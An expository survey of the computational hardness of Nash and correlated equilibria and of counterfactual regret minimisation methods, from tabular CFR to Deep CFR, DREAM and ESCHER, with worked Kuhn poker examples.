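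With many players, no uncoupled rule can be fast in every game. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein studied games with two actions per player in which each player initially knows only its own payoffs. They proved that the players must exchange a number of bits exponential in the number of players to find even an approximate Nash equilibrium, as recounted in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). If the players communicate only through their actions, each round conveys one bit per player, so learning takes exponentially many rounds. This bound also covers rules with memory and randomness.

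In 2023 Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove proved that, for some games, no deterministic, continuous rule for updating the players' strategies converges to the Nash equilibria from all starting points, even if the players know all the payoffs. Their definition of convergence also requires that arbitrarily small disturbances cannot sustain cycles outside the set of equilibria.

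The proof is topological: in their example the Nash equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all strategies has no hole. A convergent rule would have to shrink the whole space continuously onto the loop. This is impossible, just as a disc can't be shrunk onto its rim without tearing. Games with such loops are rare, but they also found a set of games with positive measure (so not just isolated examples) for which no rule of this kind converges to the ε-Nash equilibria when ε is small enough.

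### PPAD and the cost of finding a Nash equilibrium

The computational obstacle remains even when one program knows the whole game and controls all the players. Papadimitriou introduced the complexity class PPAD in 1994 to describe problems of this kind. Its standard complete problem, End-of-Line, concerns a huge set of points, each with at most one arrow coming in and one going out, so that the arrows form separate lines and loops. One given point has an arrow going out but none coming in. Its line must end somewhere, and the task is to find that end, or the beginning or end of any other line.

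The points are strings of m bits, too many to list. Two circuits S and P compute a proposed successor and predecessor for each string. In the definition that Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, uses, the string of zeros begins a line and a solution is any x with

$$P(S(x))\neq x\qquad\text{or}\qquad S(P(x))\neq x\neq 0^m .$$

Following the line from zero always finds a solution, but with m = 100 it can take about 10³⁰ steps. PPAD is the class of search problems that a polynomial-time procedure can translate into End-of-Line. Since a solution always exists, the usual methods for proving NP-hardness, which concern whether one exists, do not apply.

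For two players, the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium by following such a line, which places the problem in PPAD. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng also proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the allowed error shrinks as a power of 1/K, where K is the number of actions. The proofs turn the lines into a continuous function whose fixed points (points the function leaves unchanged) show where the lines end. They then build a game whose equilibria give approximate fixed points of that function.

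This limits every kind of learning, including uncoupled rules and neural networks. Suppose a learning rule always reached an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in time polynomial in K and 1/ε. A single computer could then solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time by simulating both players. Researchers believe this is impossible, though no one has proved it. This is a worst-case result, and many games are easy.

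The same simulation is an efficient algorithm for finding correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in normal-form games, because Hedge and the Blum–Mansour method need a number of rounds polynomial in K and 1/ε. Linear programming can also find an exact correlated equilibrium, since the equilibrium conditions are linear, but a game with many players has too many joint actions to list. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2008 algorithm by Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden that avoids listing them, provided each player has a manageable number of actions and expected payoffs are easy to compute.

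Learners that sample payoffs also need far more rounds to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, in the worst case, than to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Rubinstein proves, without any unproven complexity assumption, that for some constant ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of an n-player game requires looking up a number of payoffs exponential in n. Each round of play reveals only one payoff to each player, so model-free learners need exponentially many rounds in the worst case. Players who use a bandit algorithm such as Exp3.P, however, reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that hardly depends on n.

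### Approximate Nash equilibrium with two players

With two players and a constant error, finding a Nash equilibrium is easier. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta gave an algorithm in 2003 that takes time

$$K^{O(\log K/\epsilon^2)}$$

for payoffs between 0 and 1. This is quasi-polynomial, meaning slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential.

The algorithm works because there are approximate equilibria that use few actions. To prove this, we draw k actions at random from each player's strategy in an exact Nash equilibrium and have each player choose uniformly from its own sample. If k exceeds 2 ln(4K)/ε², then by Hoeffding's inequality there is a positive probability that every action's expected payoff against the opponent's sample is within ε/2 of its original value. Each sampled action was a best response in the exact equilibrium, so it is now at most ε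 worse than the best response. Some pair of samples is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium, and the algorithm finds one by trying all pairs. The result is important for the theory, but the algorithm is impractical for a game with K = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, where the bound requires 1,659 draws and each player has more than 10⁷⁰⁰ possible samples.

Rubinstein proves that, for some constant ε, no algorithm can do substantially better if "ETH for PPAD" is true. This hypothesis, named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis, says that End-of-Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where n is the size of the circuits. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than n by a fixed power of log n. Under this hypothesis, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes time

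$$K^{(\log K)^{1-o(1)}} .$$

The proof represents a line as a path through a high-dimensional space and defines a continuous function f whose approximate fixed points lie near the ends of lines. Two players, Alice and Bob, choose points x and y. Alice wants x to be close to y, and Bob wants y to be close to f(x), so both are satisfied only if x = y = f(x). To keep the payoff table small, each action describes only about √n coordinates of a point. Computing Bob's payoff therefore requires checking f from a small part of Alice's point, which Rubinstein makes possible with error-correcting codes and locally checkable proofs. The resulting game has K actions, where K is about $2^{\sqrt n}$, so n is about (log K)² and time $2^n$ is about $K^{\log K}$.

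*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends the lower bound to errors ε that shrink as the game grows. For these errors, too, the exponent log K/ε² of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is essentially the best possible. This proof also assumes the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI proved later the same month.

These results don't rule out fast algorithms for larger errors. Deng and colleagues report that the smallest error polynomial-time algorithms are known to guarantee is about 0.31 for two players and 1/2 for three, and that it approaches the trivial value of 1 as the number of players grows. They prove that some such increase is unavoidable under ETH for PPAD. For every fixed ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time.

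Their proof turns a game G into a larger game H in which the players' average payoff is always small. Given any strategies in H, a simple calculation either recovers an approximate equilibrium of G or shows that every player could earn almost 1 by deviating. If no player of H can gain more than ε by deviating, the calculation must recover an approximate equilibrium of G.

### When a few players may be far from optimal

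Learning in a large population might leave a few players doing badly while everyone else is close to a best response. Whether such a "weak" equilibrium is easier to find depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed. PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proof, which a verifier can check by reading a few random parts.

The conjecture concerns generalised circuits. Each variable is a number between 0 and 1, and each gate imposes a condition on a few variables, such as that one equals the sum of two others. Gates can form loops, so a variable z may have to equal 1 − z, which means z must be 1/2. A solution always exists, but finding one amounts to finding a fixed point. The conjecture is that finding a solution remains PPAD-hard for some positive constants ε and δ, even if each gate may be off by ε and a fraction δ of the gates may fail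 completely.

OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026 in "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD", part of the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). "Quasilinear" means that the translation from End-of-Line increases the size of the problem by at most logarithmic factors. This original, stronger form of the conjecture preserves lower bounds on running time as well as PPAD-hardness, so Golowich's lower bound now depends only on ETH for PPAD.

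The theorem also turns several other conditional results into unconditional statements about PPAD. It is PPAD-hard to find strategies that put all but a small constant fraction of players within a small constant of a best response, even if each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) derives hardness with constant error for a market where people buy shares of goods with artificial money. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) uses the conjecture to derive a similar result for Markov games.

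*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) calculates how large the two tolerances can be. If every gate must hold to within ε, the problem is PPAD-complete for ε < 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for ε ≥ 1/6. If more than a fifth of the gates may fail, it is solvable in polynomial time for every constant ε > 0. The δ in OpenAI's theorem therefore cannot exceed 1/5 unless every problem in PPAD is solvable in polynomial time.

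### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each. It said that 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic then released a refutation of its own, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The new algorithms take time

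$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

ETH for PPAD is a different hypothesis, but a fast algorithm for 3-SAT also speeds up End-of-Line. The following argument is a derivation, not a published theorem. Let n be the number of gates in the circuits S and P. We can write the condition that x is a solution as a 3-SAT formula with order n variables and clauses by adding a variable for each gate's output. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes this standard encoding. The formula is always satisfiable because End-of-Line always has a solution. To find one, we fix the bits of x one at a time and use the new algorithm to check that the formula is still satisfiable. This needs at most m calls, so End-of-Line takes no longer than the running time above, apart from constants in the exponent.

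A strict version of ETH for PPAD, with a lower bound of $2^{cn}$, is therefore false. The new algorithm does not contradict Rubinstein's version, as Deng and colleagues note. That version allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of any fixed power of log n, and the algorithm reduces it by less than a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. In Rubinstein's game n is about (log K)², so the reduction is less than a power of log log K, which is absorbed by the o(1) in the lower bound. The factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ also falls so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.66 when n is $2^{100}$.

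A larger improvement could also refute Rubinstein's version. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{0.99}}$ would, through the same encoding, solve End-of-Line too quickly. Brunner and colleagues consider it plausible that no such algorithm exists. Even if none exists, ETH for PPAD could be false, since End-of-Line may be easier than 3-SAT. The PPAD-completeness results and the lower bounds on payoff queries and communication do not depend on either hypothesis.

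### Correlated equilibria in games with many strategies

Correlated equilibrium loses much of its computational advantage when players have very many strategies. In an extensive-form game, a strategy specifies an action for every information set. A player with 30 information sets and two actions at each therefore has more than a billion strategies, and linear programming over all of them is impractical. The tree-of-copies method for low swap regret takes polynomial time only if the allowed error stays constant as the game grows.

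Anagnostides and colleagues relate correlated equilibria to what they call fixed sets. A fixed set of a function f is a finite set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the values of f at points in the set. A fixed point is a fixed set with one member. The connection appears in a game where Alice chooses a point x and Bob chooses a point y. Alice loses the squared distance from x to y, and Bob loses the squared distance from y to f(x). When a referee recommends x to Alice, her best response is the average of the y's that Bob may be recommended alongside it, so in a correlated equilibrium x must equal that average. Likewise, each y recommended to Bob must equal the average of f(x) over the x's that Alice may be recommended alongside it. Every x recommended to Alice is therefore a weighted average of the values of f at points recommended to her, so her recommendations form a fixed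 set.

Finding a fixed set is PPAD-hard if the solution must be both short and accurate. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, for any polynomial limit on the number of points, the problem is hard at some error that shrinks polynomially with the dimension. Without the limit, error ε is easy to reach by starting at any point and applying f about 1/ε times. Each point after the first is the value of f at the previous point, so the average error shrinks as the list grows. The hardness proof requires one set of weights to work for several functions that each move only part of the way from x to f(x), which forces one of the points to be close to a fixed point of f.

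The result also holds for correlated equilibria of games like Alice and Bob's and of polytope games. In a polytope game, linear inequalities define the strategies, and each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy. When the number of players is constant, finding a correlated equilibrium supported on a polynomially long list of joint strategies in these games is PPAD-hard if the error must be exponentially small. With OpenAI's theorem, the problem is PPAD-hard even if the error shrinks only polynomially. A record of T rounds of learning lists at most T joint strategies, so these results also limit what learning can find efficiently.

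*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) studies game trees in which players never forget what they knew or did, and a referee recommends a complete strategy to each player before play begins. Its procedure computes a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, reduces it to a short list of joint strategies, and finds exact probabilities for that list by linear programming. Finding the approximate Nash equilibrium is in PPAD, so computing the correlated equilibrium is too. If the tree has N endings, the list needs at most 1 + N(N − 1) joint strategies.

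They also prove that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players under particular quadratic limits on the length of the list. A polynomial-time algorithm that produces a longer list, or describes the distribution in another way, could still exist. Finding a correlated equilibrium whose total payoff exceeds a given threshold is harder still. Cheval and colleagues report that Florian Horn proved this version EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in every case.

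These difficulties arise because the referee reveals a complete strategy and a player may replace it with any other. In the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed in 2008, the referee instead reveals each recommended action only when the player reaches the corresponding information set. An algorithm can compute such an equilibrium in polynomial time.

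## How is regret minimised in long games with hidden information?

In a two-player zero-sum game, players approach a Nash equilibrium if they both have low external regret, which they can achieve even when the game tree is large. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) runs a small learner at every information set and combines the results. The original version uses the complete rules of the game. Later versions learn from sampled play instead, and the newest also use neural networks in place of tables.

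### Too many plans

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has three cards, Jack, Queen and King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. Player 1 either checks or bets one more chip. If player 1 checks, player 2 can check or bet. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains 2 chips if a bet was called, and 1 otherwise.

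Each player has six information sets with two actions at each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 complete plans. Hedge could treat each plan as one action and keep 64 weights. Leduc poker, a common test game with six cards and two rounds of betting, has 936 information sets across both players. Each has at least two actions, so there are at least 2⁹³⁶ pairs of plans, or about 10²⁸¹.

Under full feedback, the exponential growth in the number of plans hardly affects how many rounds Hedge needs, because its regret depends on the number of plans only through its logarithm. But Hedge must still store and update a weight for every plan. Under bandit feedback, the number of rounds would also grow in proportion to the number of plans. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) to avoid the exponential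 growth in weights. Gabriele Farina and colleagues showed in 2022 that a program can also use the structure of the game tree to simulate Hedge over all the plans without listing them.

### Regret at one information set

CFR asks how good each action at an information set would be if the player had tried to get there. Let h be a position in information set I, and let $\pi_{-i}(h)$ be the probability that chance and the opponent make all their moves leading to h. Let $\pi(ha,z)$ be the probability that play then goes from h, after action a, to the ending z. The counterfactual value of a is

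$$v_i(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\sum_z\pi(ha,z)\,u_i(z).$$

The player's own probability of reaching I does not appear. If σ(I, a) is the probability with which the player currently chooses a, its counterfactual value at I is $v_i(I)=\sum_a\sigma(I,a)v_i(I,a)$, and its regret for not having chosen a is

$$r(I,a)=v_i(I,a)-v_i(I).$$

Suppose that both Kuhn players start by choosing every action with probability 1/2. Player 1 has the Queen and has checked, and player 2 has bet. Player 2 must have the Jack or the King. Each deal has probability 1/6, and player 2 bets half the time, so each position has weight 1/12:

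| Player 2's card | Weight | Payoff for folding | Payoff for calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/12 | −1 | 2 |
| King | 1/12 | −1 | −2 |

Folding has a counterfactual value of −1/6 and calling has a value of 0. The current strategy, which chooses each action half the time, has a value of −1/12. The regret is therefore 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. CFR adds these regrets to the totals for this information set and applies regret matching, so player 1 will always call here in the next round.

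The same arithmetic at player 1's first decision with the Queen gives betting a value of 1/6 and checking a value of −1/12. In the second round, player 1 therefore always bets with the Queen and never faces the bet in the table, but CFR still updates that information set. Player 2's update makes it always bet after a check if it has the Jack or the King, so each position now has weight 1/6. Folding is now worth −1/3 and calling is still worth 0, which brings the total regrets to −5/12 for folding and 1/12 for calling. If CFR had also weighted the update by player 1's own probability of checking, the update would have been zero, and player 1 would have learned nothing about this decision until it started checking again.

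The average strategy does use the player's own probabilities:

$$\bar\sigma(I,a)=\frac{\sum_t\pi_i^t(I)\,\sigma^t(I,a)}{\sum_t\pi_i^t(I)},$$

where $\pi_i^t(I)$ is the probability that player i makes its own moves leading to I in round t. After two rounds, player 1's average strategy with the Queen still calls only half the time. Although its second strategy always calls, that strategy never reaches the decision, so it has no weight in the average.

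### Why small local regrets are enough

CFR is based on the theorem that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues left the proof to a longer version of their paper, but a short proof exists.

Compare the player's strategy σ in one round with an alternative σ′, while the opponent's play stays the same. Change σ into σ′ one information set at a time, starting with the earliest decisions. At I, the player already uses σ′ for the decisions before I and still uses σ for those after it. Changing the decision at I therefore alters its expected payoff by the average of r(I, a) under σ′, multiplied by the probability that σ′ makes the moves leading to I. Adding up all the changes gives

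$$u_i(\sigma',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)=\sum_I\pi_i^{\sigma'}(I)\sum_a\sigma'(I,a)\,r(I,a).$$

Now add up T rounds, and let $R^T(I,a)$ be the total regret for a at I. The probabilities on the right are at most 1, so whatever σ′ is,

$$R_i^T\;\le\;\sum_I\Big[\max_a R^T(I,a)\Big]_+ .$$

The proof requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Otherwise, the positions in one information set could follow different moves by the same player, and $\pi_i^{\sigma'}(I)$ would not be a single number. *Learning in Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) states the guarantee under the same condition.

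Any no-regret algorithm can do the learning at an information set. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present CFR in this general form. With regret matching, each local regret is at most $\Delta\sqrt{AT}$, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs and A is the largest number of actions. If the player has N information sets, its average regret is at most

$$\frac{\Delta\,N\sqrt A}{\sqrt T}.$$

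In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies therefore approach Nash equilibrium at the usual rate of 1/√T.

The factor N often makes the bound looser than necessary. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues group a player's information sets by the player's own earlier moves and replace N with the sum of the square roots of the group sizes. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has three information sets before its first move and three after checking, so the factor falls from 6 to 2√3, or about 3.5. This lowers the bound on player 1's average regret from 34/√T to 20/√T. With 500 cards, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 45.

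### From the theorem to poker

Zinkevich and colleagues applied CFR to two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 9 × 10¹⁷ positions. They first grouped similar hands to get a smaller game with 1.65 × 10¹² positions and 57 million information sets. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the exploitability was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths.

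This exploitability is for the smaller game. An opponent who distinguishes hands that the program treats as the same could win more. Zinkevich and colleagues could not compute exploitability in the full game, so they played their programs against each other and against earlier ones. The programs that grouped hands more finely won consistently.

Grouping hands was necessary because CFR keeps a number for every action at every information set. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that limit hold'em would need 523 terabytes, even if hands that differ only by swapping suits share an entry. Earlier programs assigned each information set to a single group, but the paper's method gives it a mixture of several shared strategies. In the paper's poker tests, this method reduced exploitability faster than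 ordinary grouping did with the same memory.

Changes to the regret totals also make CFR faster. CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets negative totals to zero, updates the players in turn and gives later strategies more weight in the average. In the Kuhn example, the total for folding was −5/12. If player 2 now stops bluffing with the Jack but still bets with the King, folding gains 1/6 per round over calling. The total then becomes positive after three rounds under plain CFR and after one under CFR+. CFR+ made it possible to solve limit hold'em almost exactly in 2015.

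Discounted CFR shrinks old totals, so that mistakes in the first rounds matter less. Predictive CFR+ adds a forecast that the last regret will occur again, as Optimistic Hedge does with losses. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, describe DCFR+ and PDCFR+, which combine these changes. At the start of round t, DCFR+ multiplies each total by

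$$\frac{(t-1)^\alpha}{(t-1)^\alpha+1}$$

before adding the new regret and resetting negative results to zero. With α = 2, this factor is 1/2 in the second round and 100/101 in the eleventh.

### Why plain CFR is model-based

To compute a counterfactual value, plain CFR needs the payoff at every ending, the probability of every chance event and the opponent's strategy. It must also go through the whole game tree in every round. These requirements make it model-based, although it never searches ahead during play. Lanctot and colleagues found that one round took 28 to 120 seconds in four test games with 22 to 98 million positions each.

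Zinkevich and colleagues saved time by sampling the cards. For each sampled deal, their program went through all the possible betting, which left only 18,496 positions to visit. Monte Carlo CFR, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2009, extends sampling to the players' moves. It samples part of the game tree and corrects for the probability of choosing that part, as Exp3 corrects for the probability of choosing an action.

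External sampling, one version of Monte Carlo CFR, samples the moves of chance and the opponent but tries every action of the player it is updating. With high probability, it needs only a constant factor more rounds than plain CFR. In a game where both players make about the same number of decisions, each round visits only about the square root of the number of positions. But it needs a simulator that can restart from any position, because after trying one action it has to return to the same position to try the next.

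Outcome sampling plays one game from start to finish and updates only the information sets along the way. *ESCHER* (2022) calls it the only model-free version of Monte Carlo CFR. Suppose the game ended at z, after passing through position h in information set I and then action a. If chance and the opponent moved with their actual probabilities, these cancel and the estimate is

$$\hat v_i(I,a)=\frac{\pi_i^\sigma(ha,z)}{\pi_i^\xi(z)}\,u_i(z).$$

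Here ξ is the strategy player i uses to sample its moves, which includes some exploration. The denominator is the probability under ξ of all of player i's moves in the game. The numerator is the probability under the current strategy σ of player i's moves after a. The estimates for all other actions at I are zero. The player needs to know only its own probabilities and the final payoff.

In one possible game from the first round of the Kuhn example, player 1 has the Queen, checks, faces a bet and calls, and player 2 shows the Jack. Player 1 made both of its moves with probability 1/2, so the estimated value of calling is 2/(1/4) = 8. If player 2 shows the King, the estimate is −8. If player 1 folds, the estimated value of folding is −4. Each of the four combinations of card and action occurs on average in one game out of 48, and in the other 44 games both estimates are zero. The averages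 are (8 − 8)/48 = 0 for calling and (−4 − 4)/48 = −1/6 for folding, as in the full calculation, although no single game gives an estimate close to both.

### Importance weights in long games

The variance grows quickly with the length of the game. Lanctot and colleagues sampled a random action 60% of the time and otherwise followed the current strategy. With three actions at each decision, a move that the current strategy never makes is then sampled with probability 0.2. If reaching an information set takes ten such moves, the payoff there is multiplied by at least 0.2⁻¹⁰, or about ten million. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) attributes the need to tune exploration carefully in deep games to this exponential growth.

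Lanctot and colleagues' regret bound for outcome sampling has an additional factor of 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of sampling any complete game. Guaranteeing a given accuracy therefore takes 1/δ² times as many rounds.

Each round is much faster, however. In 500-card Kuhn poker, one round took 46 microseconds with outcome sampling and 28 seconds with plain CFR. In Goofspiel, a card bidding game, both sampling methods brought exploitability below 0.5 after visiting a few million positions, while plain CFR needed 2.5 billion. Outcome sampling did worse than plain CFR in a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, where plain CFR could skip large parts of the game tree that the opponent never entered. Variants of Monte Carlo CFR later computed the basic strategies of the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, according to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*.

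### Baselines

A baseline is a guess at an action's value, which the learner corrects when it samples the action. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, use the estimate

$$\hat u(a)=\begin{cases} b(a)+\dfrac{\hat u_{\text{next}}-b(a)}{\xi(a)} & \text{if the player sampled } a,\\[2mm] b(a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where b(a) is the baseline and $\hat u_{\text{next}}$ is the estimated value of the position after a. The correction averages to the error in the guess, so the estimate is right on average whatever the baseline is. Only the error is divided by a small probability, instead of the whole payoff. The method starts at the end of the game and works backwards, so each estimate already includes the corrections for later moves.

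Suppose player 1 reaches the decision with the Queen and samples folding and calling equally often. On average, calling earns 1 more than folding. Without a baseline, the estimate of this difference is 4, −4 or 2, and its variance is 9. A baseline based only on player 1's card would be 0 for calling and −1 for folding, which reduces the variance to 8. A baseline that also uses player 2's card would be 2 for calling against the Jack and −2 for calling against the King. The estimate is then either 3 or −1, and its variance of 4 comes entirely from chance in the deal.

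Schmid and colleagues removed this last source of variance by updating all the hands compatible with the sampled betting at once. Their baselines were running averages of earlier estimates. In Leduc poker, their method combined with CFR+ took one million iterations to reach an exploitability that ordinary Monte Carlo CFR reached after about 250 million. The variance fell by a factor of about 1,000. Most of the improvement disappeared if the baselines did not depend on the action, or if the program did not carry the corrected estimates backwards. Updating all hands together requires knowledge of the deck, so this result does not show how much baselines help a learner that sees only one hand at a time.

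*Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games* (2019) improves the baseline estimates by recalculating them whenever the strategy changes. With certain sampling methods, the baselines become exact and the variance falls to zero.

### How many games a player must see

A player can also learn from its own seat, seeing only its own information sets, actions and payoffs. Suppose player 1 has X information sets with A actions each, and player 2 has Y information sets with B actions each. In 2021, Tadashi Kozuno and colleagues gave a method, IXOMD, that finds an ε-Nash equilibrium after about

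$$\frac{X^2A+Y^2B}{\varepsilon^2}$$

games, leaving out logarithms and factors for the length of the game. It estimates losses by importance weighting, but adds a small constant to each probability in the denominator. The estimates become slightly too low, but they can no longer become enormous. After each game, IXOMD updates only the decisions that the player actually faced.

Yu Bai and colleagues reduced the number of games needed to about (XA + YB)/ε² in 2022 by changing how the player explores. Suppose that, after choosing Left, a player always reaches the same later information set, while after choosing Right it may reach any of 99, depending on what it observes. If it explores evenly, it chooses each action with probability 1/2. To evaluate a strategy that always goes Right, it must then give results a weight of 2 at each of the 99 information sets, for a total of 198. Balanced exploration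 chooses each action in proportion to the number of information sets that follow, so it chooses Right with probability 0.99 and Left with probability 0.01. The weights for always going Right are then 1/0.99 at each of the 99 information sets, which add up to 100, and the single weight for always going Left is 1/0.01, which is also 100. No strategy needs especially many games to evaluate, and this remains true in deep trees, where exploring evenly can be exponentially worse.

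Apart from the omitted factors, no method can do better in every game. If a player sees one of X equally likely cards and then faces a separate bandit problem with A actions for each card, it needs about A/ε² visits to each card, or XA/ε² games in total. Bai and colleagues proved a lower bound of this order.

In 2023, Côme Fiegel and colleagues determined how the number of games needed for learning depends on the length of the game, $H$. In the worst case, a learner needs at least about $H(A_X+B_Y)/\varepsilon^2$ games, where $A_X$ and $B_Y$ are the players' total numbers of actions over all information sets. Their Balanced FTRL algorithm achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Like the methods of Bai and colleagues, it needs the structure of the player's information sets in advance, but not the payoffs, probabilities or opponent's options. Their Adaptive FTRL algorithm learns the structure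 during play and needs about $H$ times as many games.

Playing this many games is practical only when the game is small. Flop hold'em, which is limit hold'em with only the first two rounds of betting, has about 1.5 billion information sets. With at least two actions at each, (XA + YB)/ε² is at least about 30 trillion games for an error of 1% of the payoff range. The lower bound applies to games in which experience at one information set is useless at all others. But similar poker hands should usually be played in similar ways, and a neural network can apply what it learns from one hand to others like it.

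### Deep CFR

Deep CFR, which Noam Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the table of regrets with a neural network. The network takes a description of an information set, such as the player's cards and the betting so far, and predicts the accumulated regret of each action. As Xu and colleagues explain, the predictions are off by a factor that depends on how often the program visited the information set. The factor is the same for every action there, so it cancels in regret matching.

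In each round, Deep CFR samples part of the game tree and adds the estimated regrets to a memory that keeps a random selection from all rounds. It then trains a network from scratch on this memory. A second network learns to imitate the average strategy. Deep CFR usually uses external sampling, so it still needs a simulator that can return to a position and try every action.

Brown and colleagues tested Deep CFR on flop hold'em and full limit hold'em against neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). In NFSP, one network learns a best response and another imitates the player's past best responses. In flop hold'em, Deep CFR's exploitability was 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 47 for NFSP. In limit hold'em, Deep CFR beat NFSP by 43 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

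Deep CFR can also use outcome sampling, which removes the need to revisit positions, but the network then has to learn from the highly variable estimates described above.

### DREAM

DREAM (Eric Steinberger, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown, 2020) uses outcome sampling with a learned baseline. An additional network predicts the expected payoff of each action at a complete position, including both players' hidden cards. Its training target is the reward after the move plus the network's own estimate for the next position, much as in Q-learning. DREAM uses these predictions to correct its sampled payoff estimates, then trains a regret network on the corrected estimates, as Deep CFR does.

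DREAM's baseline can use both players' hands because the program controls both players during training. This requires no knowledge of the rules and no restarts, so DREAM is model-free. However, it uses more information in training than the methods of Kozuno, Bai and Fiegel, which learn only from what one player observes. DREAM's final strategy uses only what the player can see.

Steinberger and colleagues tested DREAM on Leduc poker and flop hold'em. It did better than earlier model-free methods and was competitive with methods that use a simulator.

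### ESCHER

DREAM still divides the baseline's errors by the probabilities of the sampled moves. *ESCHER* avoids this division by using the learned values directly. Its value network also predicts payoffs from complete positions. Whenever the player visits position h, the program records the difference between the predicted value of each action and the predicted value of the current strategy:

$$\hat r(I,a)=\hat q(h,a)-\hat v(h).$$

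The player being updated samples its moves from a fixed strategy, while the opponent uses its current one. Let w(I) be the probability that the fixed strategy makes the player's moves leading to I. If the predicted values are exact, the average contribution to the regret total is

$$w(I)\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\big[q(h,a)-v(h)\big]=w(I)\,r(I,a).$$

Every action's regret at I is therefore multiplied by the same factor w(I), which never changes because the sampling strategy is fixed. Regret matching depends only on the ratios between the total regrets, so it produces the same strategy as it would with the true regrets. If the player sampled from its changing current strategy, w(I) would change too, and some rounds would count more than others.

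In tests that included phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, board games with hidden moves, ESCHER's regret estimates had orders of magnitude lower variance than DREAM's. ESCHER also reached lower exploitability than DREAM and NFSP, and its advantage grew with game size. In dark chess, where players see only the squares they can move to, ESCHER won more than 90% of its games against both DREAM and NFSP.

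ESCHER's estimates are biased whenever its predicted values are wrong, while DREAM's are right on average even if its value network is poor. Xu and colleagues chose DREAM's approach for their own method because ESCHER needs accurate values, which take a long time to learn.

### Discounted and predictive networks

Deep CFR and DREAM approximate plain CFR or a version that gives later rounds more weight. They cannot approximate DCFR+ in the same way, because DCFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero. The effect of each reset depends on the totals in earlier rounds, which a memory of samples mixed from many rounds does not preserve.

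Xu and colleagues instead train each new network on the previous network's output plus the latest regrets. For DCFR+, the training target for action a at information set I is

$$\max\big(R^{t-1}(I,a),0\big)\frac{(t-1)^\alpha}{(t-1)^\alpha+1}+\bar r^{\,t}(I,a),$$

where $R^{t-1}$ is the previous network's prediction and $\bar r^{\,t}$ is a new estimate that uses DREAM's kind of baseline. The program empties this memory after every round. The predictive version, VR-DeepPDCFR+, has another network that learns the latest estimates alone and uses them as a forecast for the next round.

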